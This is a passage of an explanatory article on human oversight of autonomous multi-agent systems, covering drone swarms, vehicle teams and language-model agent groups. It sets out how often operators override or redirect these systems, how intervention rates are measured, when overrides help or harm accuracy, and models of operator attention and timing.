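# Human intervention in autonomous multi-agent systems: how often operators override and whether it improves outcomes

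## What it means to intervene in an autonomous group

An autonomous multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles or software programs that carry out a shared task without step-by-step human direction. Examples include drones searching a disaster area, a fleet of driverless taxis, and a set of AI agents writing a program together. Most such groups still have a human operator, who can see some of what the group is doing and send it commands. Human intervention means using those commands to stop, reverse or redirect the group while it works. How often operators intervene does not show whether the group does better than it would have done alone.

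### Supervisory control

Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a person who sets the starting conditions for a computer, receives information from it and occasionally adjusts it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and motors. The term comes from the office, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff work out the details. The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning something for the next plan. Intervening here means interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency by hand. One supervisor can oversee many automatic controllers at once, so the scheme extends to groups.

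How much the supervisor does depends on how much the machine may do unasked. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-step scale of automation, and engineers still use versions of it. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer acts and ignores the person. Most supervised groups sit in the middle. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this is a change of kind, though the scale presents it as one more step. If the human does nothing, the suggestion is dropped at level 5 but carried out at level 6.

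Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives a well-known version, for weapons, of the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both without a command, but an operator can override it. The labels fit single decisions better than whole systems. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. When the car brakes in an emergency, it acts too fast for the driver to correct it.

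A human on the loop may have too little time to intervene effectively. Human Rights Watch cites the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, who says the operator of a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells has about half a second to veto a shot.

### Override, redirection and approval

An override stops or reverses a choice that the group has made or is making. Sheridan and Hennessy give an everyday example in which a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" while the doors are closing.

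A redirection changes the group's goal, priorities or attention without rejecting any of its choices. For example, a restaurant manager redirects the kitchen by asking the cooks, who have made no mistake, to serve table six first because the guests have a train to catch.

An approval is a yes that the system waits for, as when a bank holds a large transfer until the customer taps "confirm".

Overrides and redirections are interventions. Refusing an approval request counts as an override because it stops the system's choice, but granting one is not in itself an intervention, because it lets the system do what it had already proposed. An operator who approves two hundred requests in a day may not have intervened once, and may not have read them either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one prompt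 after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. An operator who watches carefully and finds nothing to correct also adds nothing to a count of interventions. Baum and Laux point out that such watching still has value, because the operator would have caught a bad decision if there had been one.

Some commands can be either overrides or redirections, depending on the situation. "Leave the north field and search the south" is an override if the group had chosen the north field by its own reasoning, and a redirection if the operator's goal has changed since the group set out.

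### How a command reaches the group

The three kinds of group differ in where their decisions get made, and so in what an operator can get hold of.

**Swarms.** In a swarm, or collective, many robots follow local rules. Each robot reacts to its own state and its nearby surroundings, including its neighbours, and the behaviour of the whole emerges from those reactions (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, 2015). There is no overall plan. An operator can broadcast a new setting to every robot, but many methods influence only some of them and rely on the robots' interactions to spread the effect. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues) compared two such methods. With selection, the operator picks out a subgroup and commands it. With a beacon, the operator puts a marker in the environment that influences any robots that come within range.

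An operator can also steer leaders, robots that the others follow. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014), the swarm chose its leaders so that every robot was at most one, two or three communication links away from a leader. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) also describes "predators", which the operator uses to drive robots away. The set of methods has been fairly stable, and *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) still lists broadcasts, subgroup selection, parameter tuning and leaders. With these methods, an operator can steer a very large swarm using a handful of commands, but loses fine-grained control over individual robots (*Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, 2019).

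**Vehicle teams.** A team of drones or ground vehicles usually has a plan. A program called a planner keeps a list of tasks and assigns them to vehicles. The operator might add a search area, raise the priority of a target, move a job from one vehicle to another or reject a proposed schedule, and the planner then computes new assignments. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) distinguishes changing high-level plans in this way from controlling a robot's individual actions. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes a variant borrowed from team sports, the "playbook" style, in which the human calls a play such as grouping or searching and the play triggers a predictable pattern of behaviour. Researchers have used simple plays to manage simulated teams of 50 to 200 robots.

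In a group of language-model agents, each member is a program built around a large language model, a system trained to produce text. The model picks a step, uses a tool such as a code editor or a web browser, reads the result and picks the next step. One agent, the orchestrator, often assigns subtasks to others that plan, execute or check. The operator can interrupt the run, type a correction in ordinary language, or discard a step and do it by hand. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes a customer-service product in which a supervisor reads the live conversations of AI agents and can transfer any of them to a human colleague.

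These groups are not easy to correct, even though typing a sentence is easier than placing a beacon. A correction given to one agent helps the others only if that agent passes it on, and Mitchell and colleagues list missing information between agents as one way these systems fail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that an operator who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later tool call. There may also be no obvious moment to step in. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that produce streams of tiny, low-stakes actions whose combined effect can still be severe. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of having the agents.

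### How a group chooses: bees, recruitment and quorum

Judging whether an override helped requires a task with a right answer. Swarm research has a standard one, the best-of-n decision, in which a group must pick the best of n options. Honeybees face it when they look for a new home. Part of the colony leaves the hive and waits on a nearby branch while scouts search. A scout that finds a promising hollow inspects it, then flies back and dances to advertise it, dancing more for a better site. Other bees then visit the site and, if they like it, advertise it too. This process, called recruitment, is self-reinforcing because each new supporter can recruit more. When enough scouts back one site, they have reached a quorum, and the bees settle on that site and fly to it.

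Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, gave simulated collectives of 200 drones a version of this procedure. Each site $i$ has a value $v_i$ between 0 and 1, and $N_i$ of the $N$ robots favour it at a given moment. In the simpler of their two models, an uncommitted robot in the hub (the collective's meeting place) joins the supporters of site $i$ with probability

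$$P_i = \frac{v_i N_i}{N}.$$

Robots also abandon poor sites sooner than good ones, and supporters of one site can make a supporter of another uncommitted again. Each robot keeps a short queue of recent messages instead of counting votes across the whole group. It detects a quorum when fifteen messages in a row come from robots that are in the same state and support the same site.

A known weakness of the procedure is that a mediocre site close to the hub can gather support before the group has considered an excellent distant one, because robots find a nearby site sooner and return from it faster. Suppose the best site has value 1.0 and 20 supporters, while a closer site has value 0.7 and already has 40. The formula gives the best site a recruitment probability of 1.0 × 20/200 = 0.10 and the closer one 0.7 × 40/200 = 0.14, so the group is drifting towards the worse site.

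An operator can intervene through the interface that Cody and colleagues built. Its "investigate" command turns ten uncommitted robots into supporters of a chosen site. Using it once on the best site raises the number of supporters there to 30 and the probability to 0.15, just ahead of its rival. This is a redirection, because the operator has changed only a twentieth of the collective and recruitment may win over the others, though the nearer site's scouts still have the shorter trip. Two other commands are stronger. "Abandon" withdraws the group's support from a site, which is an override if the group was leaning that way. "Decide" commits two robots to a site that at least 30% of the group already favours, and those two quickly lead the others to commit.

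By the same arithmetic, an operator who mistakenly sent ten robots to the worse site would have raised its probability from 0.14 to 0.175.

### What supervision asks of the operator

Workload is the demand that a job puts on the person doing it. Researchers usually measure it by asking that person. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), for example, is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The score is a weighted sum of these ratings.

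Another measure is the share of time the operator is busy. It treats the operator as a single service counter with a queue, an approach that Hussein and Abbass describe for people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. Someone who handles 20 requests an hour at 90 seconds each is busy 50% of the time. If the measure counts only requests, it leaves out the effort of watching, which may be most of the job. Researchers also measure workload through bodily signals such as brain activity and heart rate. Hussein and Abbass report that performance suffers when workload is very high, and also when it is very low, because an underused operator becomes an onlooker.

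An operator's ability to intervene usefully depends on situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Cody and colleagues tested each level by asking questions during the task. "Which collective is investigating Target 1?" tested perception, asking which target would be best for a given collective tested understanding, and asking which collective would decide next tested prediction. Prediction probably matters most for overrides, because an operator has to know where a half-formed choice is heading to judge whether it needs stopping.

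Automation tends to erode this awareness. Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice and context its operator has when they need to intervene.

An operator's trust in the group also affects when they intervene. An operator who trusts the group too much lets its bad choices stand. One form of this is automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Hussein and Abbass mention an evacuation experiment in which people followed a robot even when it led them to the exit by a roundabout route. An operator who trusts the group too little makes harmful overrides, reversing choices that would have been right. Distrust also takes up time. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that a doubtful supervisor may keep checking low-level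 functions and eventually prefer to do the whole task by hand. They add that operators act on how trustworthy the system seems to them, whether or not that impression is accurate. An operator may therefore intervene more because the group is performing worse, or only because it appears to be.

### Two expectations about the operator

One view is that the operator supplies something the group lacks. Kolling and colleagues' 2015 survey gives three reasons to expect this. A person can notice and make up for flaws in the automation, have information that never reaches the robots' sensors, and tell the group when the mission has changed. For example, a rescue coordinator who has just heard by radio that a bridge is out knows something the drones can't learn by recruiting one another. If this view is right, interventions should make decisions more accurate, especially where the group's own information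 is poor or skewed, as with the distant site.

The rival view is that the operator disturbs a process that would have gone well. A collective reaches a good choice by pooling many separate assessments, which takes time. An operator who sees only a summary on a screen can mistake the unfinished process for indecision or error. If the operator intervenes early, one person's impression replaces two hundred inspections. Roundtree and colleagues cite work in which operators exerted so much control that the automation never had a chance to operate. On this view, a supervised group should do no better than the same group left alone, and often worse, even though the operator works hard throughout.

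## Counting interventions and testing whether they helped

To find out which of these expectations is right, researchers need to know how often operators step in and how much better or worse the group does as a result. Each field divides its count of interventions by something different, so many published rates can't be compared.

### Rates and their denominators

In their experiment with collectives of 200 drones, Cody and colleagues reported commands per decision per minute:

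$$\text{request frequency}=\frac{\text{commands given during a decision}}{\text{length of the decision in minutes}}$$

Cody and colleagues counted every command, even the mild "investigate". They also counted overrides separately, per operator in a set of 12 decisions. An override was an "abandon" command against a site that at least 10% of the collective already supported, and they use the word "intervention" only for these commands.

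The choice of unit matters even within this one experiment. With the simpler decision model, operators gave 0.61 commands per minute on easy decisions, where the best site was close to the hub, and 0.50 on difficult ones, where it was far away. But the difficult decisions took twice as long (4.2 minutes against 2.1), so multiplying the averages gives roughly 2.1 commands per difficult decision and 1.3 per easy one.

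For vehicle teams, a natural measure of intervention is the share of the planner's proposed plans that the operator changed. Cummings, How and colleagues put this share at about 30% in a 2011 experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*.

For AI agents that work through a conversation, the unit of measurement is often a turn or a session. In Anthropic's figures for its coding agent Claude Code, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic counted automatic approval per session, and The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. The 20% and 5% figures aren't comparable because a session can contain many turns.

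For agents that operate a web browser, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, defined four measures. An intervention here is an unbroken run of steps that the human takes. For one user, let $I$ be the number of interventions, $H$ the number of human steps and $A$ the number of agent steps, all added up over the user's tasks. Then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{I}{A+H},\qquad \text{intensity}=\frac{H}{A},$$

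$$\text{position}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\text{human steps}}\frac{t}{T},\qquad \text{handback rate}=\frac{\text{interventions after which the agent acts again}}{I},$$

where $t$ is the place of a human step in a task of $T$ steps. A position near 1 means that the user steps in late. A handback rate of 0 means that the user, once in control, always finishes the task alone. The definition leaves out a correction that the user types without taking over. It also includes a takeover to solve a captcha, where the user isn't rejecting anything.

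Even a single paper can use different denominators for the same measure. Guo and colleagues define intensity as human steps divided by agent steps, but their results table describes it as the percentage of human actions, which implies dividing by all steps. Their dataset has 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, so intensity is 54% by the formula and 35% by the table's description.

An invented log shows how far apart the measures can be. A team of web agents books travel for a conference in two sessions, each with 50 steps and lasting 20 minutes. The agents make eight decisions, such as which hotel to use. The work falls into ten turns, each running from a message by the operator to the agents' next stop. The operator takes over four times, each time in a different turn:

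- Morning, steps 10–11: reverses the choice of flight and hands control back.
- Morning, steps 30–32: reverses the choice of hotel and hands control back.
- Afternoon, step 20: moves an urgent visa form to the top of the list and hands control back.
- Afternoon, steps 47–50: rejects the agents' choice of restaurant and finishes the booking by hand.

The visa form is a redirection and the other three are overrides.

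| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an intervention | 2 / 2 | 100% |
| Interventions per decision | 4 / 8 | 0.5 |
| Turns with an intervention | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Interventions per minute | 4 / 40 | 0.1 |
| Overrides per 12 decisions | 12 × 3 / 8 | 4.5 |
| Intervention frequency | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Intervention intensity | 10 / 90 | 11% |
| Normalised position | 6.56 / 10 | 0.66 |
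| Handback rate | 3 / 4 | 75% |

Someone who wanted the agents to look independent could quote the 4%, and someone who wanted them to look helpless could quote the 100%.

Software updates can also change the units. If an update makes the agents log every click as a separate step, turning their 90 steps into 270, intervention frequency falls from 4% to 1.4% even though nobody has behaved differently. Longer turns have the opposite effect, because they give the user more time to interrupt. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting a turn, the chance for a turn twice as long is $1-0.95^2$, or about 9.8%. So experienced users could produce a rise like Anthropic's, from 5% to 9%, just by giving the agent longer jobs, without interrupting more often per minute of work.

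### Return on human effort

None of these rates takes account of how much work got done. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed one that does, called return on human effort. They had in mind fleets such as warehouse robots and driverless taxis, in which each robot does its own job and a small pool of remote supervisors helps the ones in trouble. A supervisor either resets a stuck robot or drives it for a while. The driving also becomes training data for the whole fleet, so an intervention can pay off immediately and again later. The measure is

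$$\text{ROHE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t} r_t}{1+\sum_{t} h_t}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of robots, $M$ the number of supervisors, $r_t$ the reward the fleet earns at time step $t$, and $h_t$ the number of supervisors helping a robot at that step. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible runs, and the 1 prevents division by zero. In the experiments each completed task earned a reward of 1, and human time was in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 800 tasks and receive 20,000 steps of help, the return is 0.1 × 800 / 201, or about 0.40.

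The factor $M/N$ turns the measure into tasks per robot divided by helping time per supervisor. If 20 supervisors share the same 20,000 steps of help, the score therefore doubles to 0.80, even though the total labour is the same.

Hoque and colleagues tested the measure in simulation with 100 robots, using trained programs in place of human supervisors. They tried pools of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors on two walking tasks. The robots completed more tasks with bigger pools, though 25 and 50 supervisors produced about the same results. The return was highest with 10 supervisors, which suggests that larger pools gave help the robots didn't need.

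They also measured how much the robots had learned. After 10,000 steps of training, they ran simulated humanoid robots for another 10,000 steps in which supervisors could reset them but not drive them. The fleet that had learned from takeovers completed 771 tasks. A fleet that had learned only from prerecorded demonstrations completed none, despite receiving extra demonstrations to match the human time spent on the other fleet. The choice of which robots to help mattered much less. When supervisors had chosen robots at random, the fleet still completed 746 tasks, and on a task with a robotic hand, random choice worked better.

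Return on human effort is misleading on its own. If the same 100 robots finished only 50 tasks while the 10 supervisors stood idle, they would score 0.1 × 50 / 1 = 5, more than twelve times the score of the fleet that finished 800. Hoque and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting completed tasks. The measure also counts only the time supervisors spend helping, not the time they spend watching. In the model behind it, supervisors are perfectly aware of every robot and switch between them instantly.

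### What an override adds and what it costs

Return on human effort also leaves out what the group would have achieved unaided. When each decision has a right answer, simple arithmetic can fill that gap. It needs four shares:

- $e$: the share of decisions the group would get wrong if left alone
- $t$: the share of those wrong decisions that the operator overrides
- $c$: the share of those overrides that end on the right option
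- $f$: the share of right decisions that the operator overrides and so spoils

Overrides rescue a share $e \cdot t \cdot c$ of all decisions and spoil a share $(1-e)\cdot f$, so

$$\text{change in accuracy}=e\,t\,c-(1-e)\,f.$$

Suppose an operator overrides 60% of wrong decisions ($t=0.6$), gets 80% of those overrides right ($c=0.8$), and spoils 10% of right decisions ($f=0.1$). If a group gets 400 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the operator overrides 240 of them and corrects 192, but spoils 60 of the 600 right ones. The net gain is 132 decisions, or 13.2 percentage points. If the group gets only 50 of 1,000 wrong, the same operator corrects 24 but spoils 95 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy falls by 7.1 points, from 95% to 87.9%.

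The operator is no worse at the job with the better group, but that group makes far more right decisions that the operator can mistakenly override. With the weaker group, 80% of overrides are of wrong decisions, compared with only 24% with the better group. The share of decisions overridden also drops from 30% to 12.5%, so someone who looked only at the intervention rate might well think the operator's interventions had become less of a problem.

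The operator breaks even when rescues equal spoiled decisions, $e\,t\,c=(1-e)\,f$. Solving for $e$ gives

$$e^{*}=\frac{f}{t\,c+f}.$$

With the numbers above, $e^{*}=0.1/0.58$, or about 17%. This operator helps any group that is wrong more often than that and harms any group that is wrong less often. Solving for $f$ instead gives the largest share of right decisions an operator can spoil before doing net harm:

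| Group's error rate alone | Highest tolerable $f$ (with $t=0.6$, $c=0.8$) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

So as groups improve, operators have to become much more selective just to avoid making things worse. The largest improvement they can make also shrinks, because even a perfect operator can't gain more than $e$.

Whether real operators can manage this depends on which errors remain. If a better group fails only in subtle cases that also fool people, $t$ and $c$ fall as well, and the break-even point rises. But if it fails because it lacks a fact that the operator has, such as a bridge being out, the operator can catch most of the errors and leave almost everything else alone.

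The same reasoning gives a rule for a single decision. Suppose the operator thinks the group is wrong with probability $p$, an override fixes a wrong choice with probability $c$, and overriding a right choice always spoils it. Overriding then helps on average if $p\,c>1-p$, that is, if $p>1/(1+c)$. The operator should be more than 56% sure that the group is wrong when $c=0.8$, and more than 67% sure when $c=0.5$. So the less likely the operator is to pick the right alternative, the surer they need to be that the group is wrong.

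This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If correcting a wrong decision does $k$ times as much good as spoiling a right one does harm, the break-even error rate becomes $f/(k\,t\,c+f)$. With $k=10$, it drops from 17% to 2%. An operator who prevents a rare crash can therefore be worth having even if the group makes more small mistakes under supervision. The calculation also omits the operator's time and any delay.

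Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, applied the same accounting to AI agents, with a second AI model, the critic, in place of the human operator. The critic estimated the chance that an agent would fail as it worked. When the chance was high, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning. Their recovery rate $r$ is the share of failures that become successes, which corresponds to $t \cdot c$. Their disruption rate $d$ is the share of successes that become failures, which corresponds to $f$. Intervention helps when the failure rate is above $d/(r+d)$.

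The critic scored 0.94 on a standard measure of how well it could tell runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But on a set of questions that one agent answered correctly 64% of the time alone, every version of the intervention cut its success to below 39%. Intervention helped a little on simulated household chores, where agents nearly always failed. In a pilot of 50 tasks with one agent, the failure rate was 89%, the recovery rate about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even point of about 82%, so the rule predicted a gain. In the full set of 202 tasks, the agent's success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the best version. Human operators may disrupt fewer successful runs or recover more failing ones, but they face the same trade-off.

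### Finding out what would have happened

A log of supervised work can't supply these shares, because it doesn't record what the group would have done if left alone. Even when the right answer is known, it is hard to judge a decision that the group is still making. A group that is leaning towards a poor site in its second minute may correct itself by the fourth, in which case an override in the third would be wrongly credited with the correction.

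The most direct remedy is a no-operator baseline, in which the same group of agents does the same tasks with nobody intervening. The difference in results is the effect of having an operator at all, including any harm from delays.

Some systems can't run without an operator because they wait for human approval. For these, the baseline can be an operator who accepts everything. Cummings and colleagues compared such a "perfectly obedient" operator with nine people who sometimes changed the planner's proposals. This baseline keeps the screens and the approval step but removes the operator's judgement. They had picked the nine from 31 participants for working with the planner as instructed and performing best, so the comparison shows what good operators add, and an average operator may add less.

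To test a single intervention, researchers can replay the task from the same state with and without it. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, wrote the value of taking over a robot in state $s$ as

$$\phi(s)=V^{H}(s)-V^{R}(s),$$

where $V^{H}(s)$ is the total reward to expect if the operator drives from that state on, and $V^{R}(s)$ the total if the robot carries on by itself. They estimated both in a simulated navigation task. With software agents, a researcher can save a copy of everything just before the intervention and let both versions run. Nobody can rewind a street, so for a driverless car the second version has to be a simulation.

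Such pairs are hard to interpret because an AI agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once without any intervention. If the failure happens in the supervised run, it counts as a disruption. Some of the 56% in the household pilot may be chance failures, since an agent that succeeds in only one task out of ten will often fail to repeat a success. Chance differences in both directions cancel out on average in the overall change, but they inflate the recovery and disruption rates. Running the unsupervised version twice shows how often outcomes differ by chance.

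Without a baseline, it is tempting to compare the decisions in which operators intervened with those in which they didn't. That comparison can come out backwards, because operators tend to step in when things are going badly. Here is an invented example with 100 easy and 100 hard decisions:

| | Right with intervention | Right without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Easy decisions | 10 of 10 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
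| Hard decisions | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All decisions | 58 of 90 (64%) | 89 of 110 (81%) |

Intervention is associated with better results on both easy and hard decisions, but when the two are combined, it appears to make results 17 points worse. This is because most interventions were on hard decisions, which go wrong more often. Something similar may have happened in Cody and colleagues' experiment. With the simpler decision model, "abandon" commands had a weak negative correlation with success (−0.13), although collectives with an operator chose the best site far more often than the same collectives did alone.

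Sorting decisions by difficulty, as in the table, helps only if the researcher can see the same difficulty that the operator saw. Within the hard group, the operator may still have picked the very hardest. Swamy and colleagues modelled this habit directly. In their model, an operator who can help only one robot at a time picks robot $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\phi(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s_j)}},$$

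where $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the error rate. With two robots whose scores differ by 2, the operator picks the needier one 88% of the time. The choice is relative, so a robot may get no help simply because another one needed it more. Swamy and colleagues compared this model with one that treated every robot the operator passed over as not needing help. Tested on a simulated operator, their model picked the robot that most needed help 79% of the time and the alternative only 32%. Researchers who read a lack of intervention as a sign that all was well can make the same mistake.

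A safer approach is to choose at random which tasks get an operator. Tasks with and without an operator will then be equally difficult on average, even if no one can measure difficulty.

### Better than whom?

Even a well-run experiment can support opposite headlines, depending on what it compares the supervised system with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table gives the effect of the combination against each baseline:

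| Which did better alone | Against the human alone | Against the AI alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 370 results | +0.64 | +0.30 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| AI (249 results) | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human (121 results) | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |

The last two columns measure the same thing where the AI did better alone, and the first and last columns do where the human did better alone. Their values differ slightly because each column comes from a separate statistical model.

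On average, people did better with the AI's help than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In the same experiment, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Compared with using the AI alone, human involvement therefore lost a net four right answers per hundred reviews and gained a net 17 per hundred birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

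The natural baseline for a group supervised by an operator is the same group alone, since the question is whether to add the operator. Comparing the supervised group with a person who makes every choice shows what the group's own decision-making adds, and this is the right comparison when law or safety rules out full automation. Cody and colleagues also tested this by switching off their collectives' decision-making and leaving each choice of site to the operator. Operators were at least as accurate this way as with collectives that could decide for themselves, but they took longer and gave commands about twice as often.

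Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which the combination beats the human alone, so the +0.64 average may be too high. They found no such signs for the −0.23 average. Effects also varied widely, including by type of task. Combinations did worse on tasks that involved choosing among options or giving a number (−0.27), such as best-of-n decisions, and better on tasks that involved creating something (+0.19, though not significantly above zero). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

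In more than 95% of the systems in these experiments, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In most group supervision, the operator is on the loop, and one who is distracted or unsure changes nothing. That probably lowers both $t$ and $f$, which could make outcomes better or worse overall. AI has also improved a great deal since mid-2023, which should have moved many tasks into the row where the AI does better alone.

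Only three of the experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance. In one, the AI classified images when it estimated that it would do better than a person, and passed the rest to people. Together they classified 84% of the images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

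## Models of attention, timing and operator influence

Even an operator with excellent judgement can neglect one robot while attending to another. Engineers first modelled supervision to work out how many robots one person can look after. Later models deal with when to give a command and how strongly a swarm should respond to it.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots or agents that one operator can supervise effectively. The basic formula needs two quantities. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator takes to bring it back up. Then

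$$FO=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1.$$

If a drone can fly for 600 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 100 seconds, the operator can help six others while it flies unattended. Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can manage, is therefore 600/100 + 1 = 7.

This works only if the drones need help strictly in turn. Seven of them would keep the operator busy every second, and if two needed help at once, one would have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, $WT$, to the formula:

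$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1,\qquad WT=\sum WTQ+\sum WTSA.$$

$WTQ$ is the time a vehicle waits in the queue while the operator deals with another one, which can happen in a driverless fleet as easily as with drones. $WTSA$ is the time a vehicle waits for help because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed the need. $IT$ already includes the time a vehicle waits while the operator thinks about its problem.

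If each drone in the example spends 20 seconds in the queue and 80 seconds unnoticed, $WT$ is 100 seconds and fan-out falls to 600/200 + 1 = 4.

That answer may not be the upper limit that Cummings and Mitchell intended, because the formula counts some of the operator's work twice. A drone's full cycle now lasts 800 seconds, in which four drones need 400 seconds of help, so the operator is working only half the time. The formula counts all waiting as time the operator has used. This is reasonable for the 80 seconds when the operator is doing nothing about a problem that needs attention. But during the 20 seconds of queueing, the operator is helping another drone, and the formula has already counted that work. Counting it again lowers the estimate. The formula also treats $WT$ as fixed, although queues get longer as drones are added, so a value measured with four drones is a poor guide to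 what would happen with ten.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones that had to hit targets on a schedule. Each participant used one of four displays, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In the busier of two sessions, including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% with the system that fired by itself and by up to 67% with the other displays. Problems that nobody had noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

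Operators struggled most with a display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the ranking is weak evidence, but a tool meant to help operators could plausibly distract them in this way.

The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent. It also doesn't predict whether operators will stay within the limit it gives, and many don't. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) gave 16 people teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Each team had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze-like building. Operators earned a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots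 and lower with eight. Operators with eight robots could have left two parked, but only three of the 16 used fewer robots than they had. Most sent too many into the building and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

### When to give a command

In some swarms, waiting before giving a command produces a better result than giving it at once, a property called neglect benevolence. The swarm may improve during the wait because its robots are still adjusting to the last command. Fan-out, by contrast, is based on the assumption that a robot's performance declines while it is neglected.

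*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) shows how an operator can disrupt a swarm by sending a second command too soon after the first. An operator steered 40 simulated robots around a field to find 40 targets, and a target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together. Each robot misread a new heading by a random amount, so at first the robots set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours', until connected robots were all moving the same way. If the operator sent another heading before then, it introduced new errors and the averaging had to start again. Meanwhile, the robots drifted apart, which left them with fewer neighbours to average with and slowed the next round of agreement.

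A second command had the robots keep between 1.5 and 3 metres apart. This held the swarm together, but it could also come too early. Robots judged their neighbours' headings by watching them move, so they misjudged the heading of a neighbour that was shuffling into position.

Waiting can also help when there are no errors. Suppose a robot's speed is proportional to its distance from its goal, so that it covers about a tenth of the remaining distance each second. It is at the 10-metre mark, heading for 0, when the operator decides that it should stop at 4 metres. If the operator sends the new goal at once, the robot slows down as it approaches and takes about 41 seconds to get within 10 centimetres. If the operator waits, the robot reaches the 4-metre mark at higher speed, after about 9 seconds, and sending the new goal at that moment stops it exactly there. In a swarm, each robot would pass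 its new position at a different moment, so the best time for the command depends on the state of the whole group.

To define the best moment, let $t$ be the time at which the operator gives the new command and $C(t)$ the further time the swarm then needs to reach the new goal. The total is

$$T(t)=t+C(t),$$

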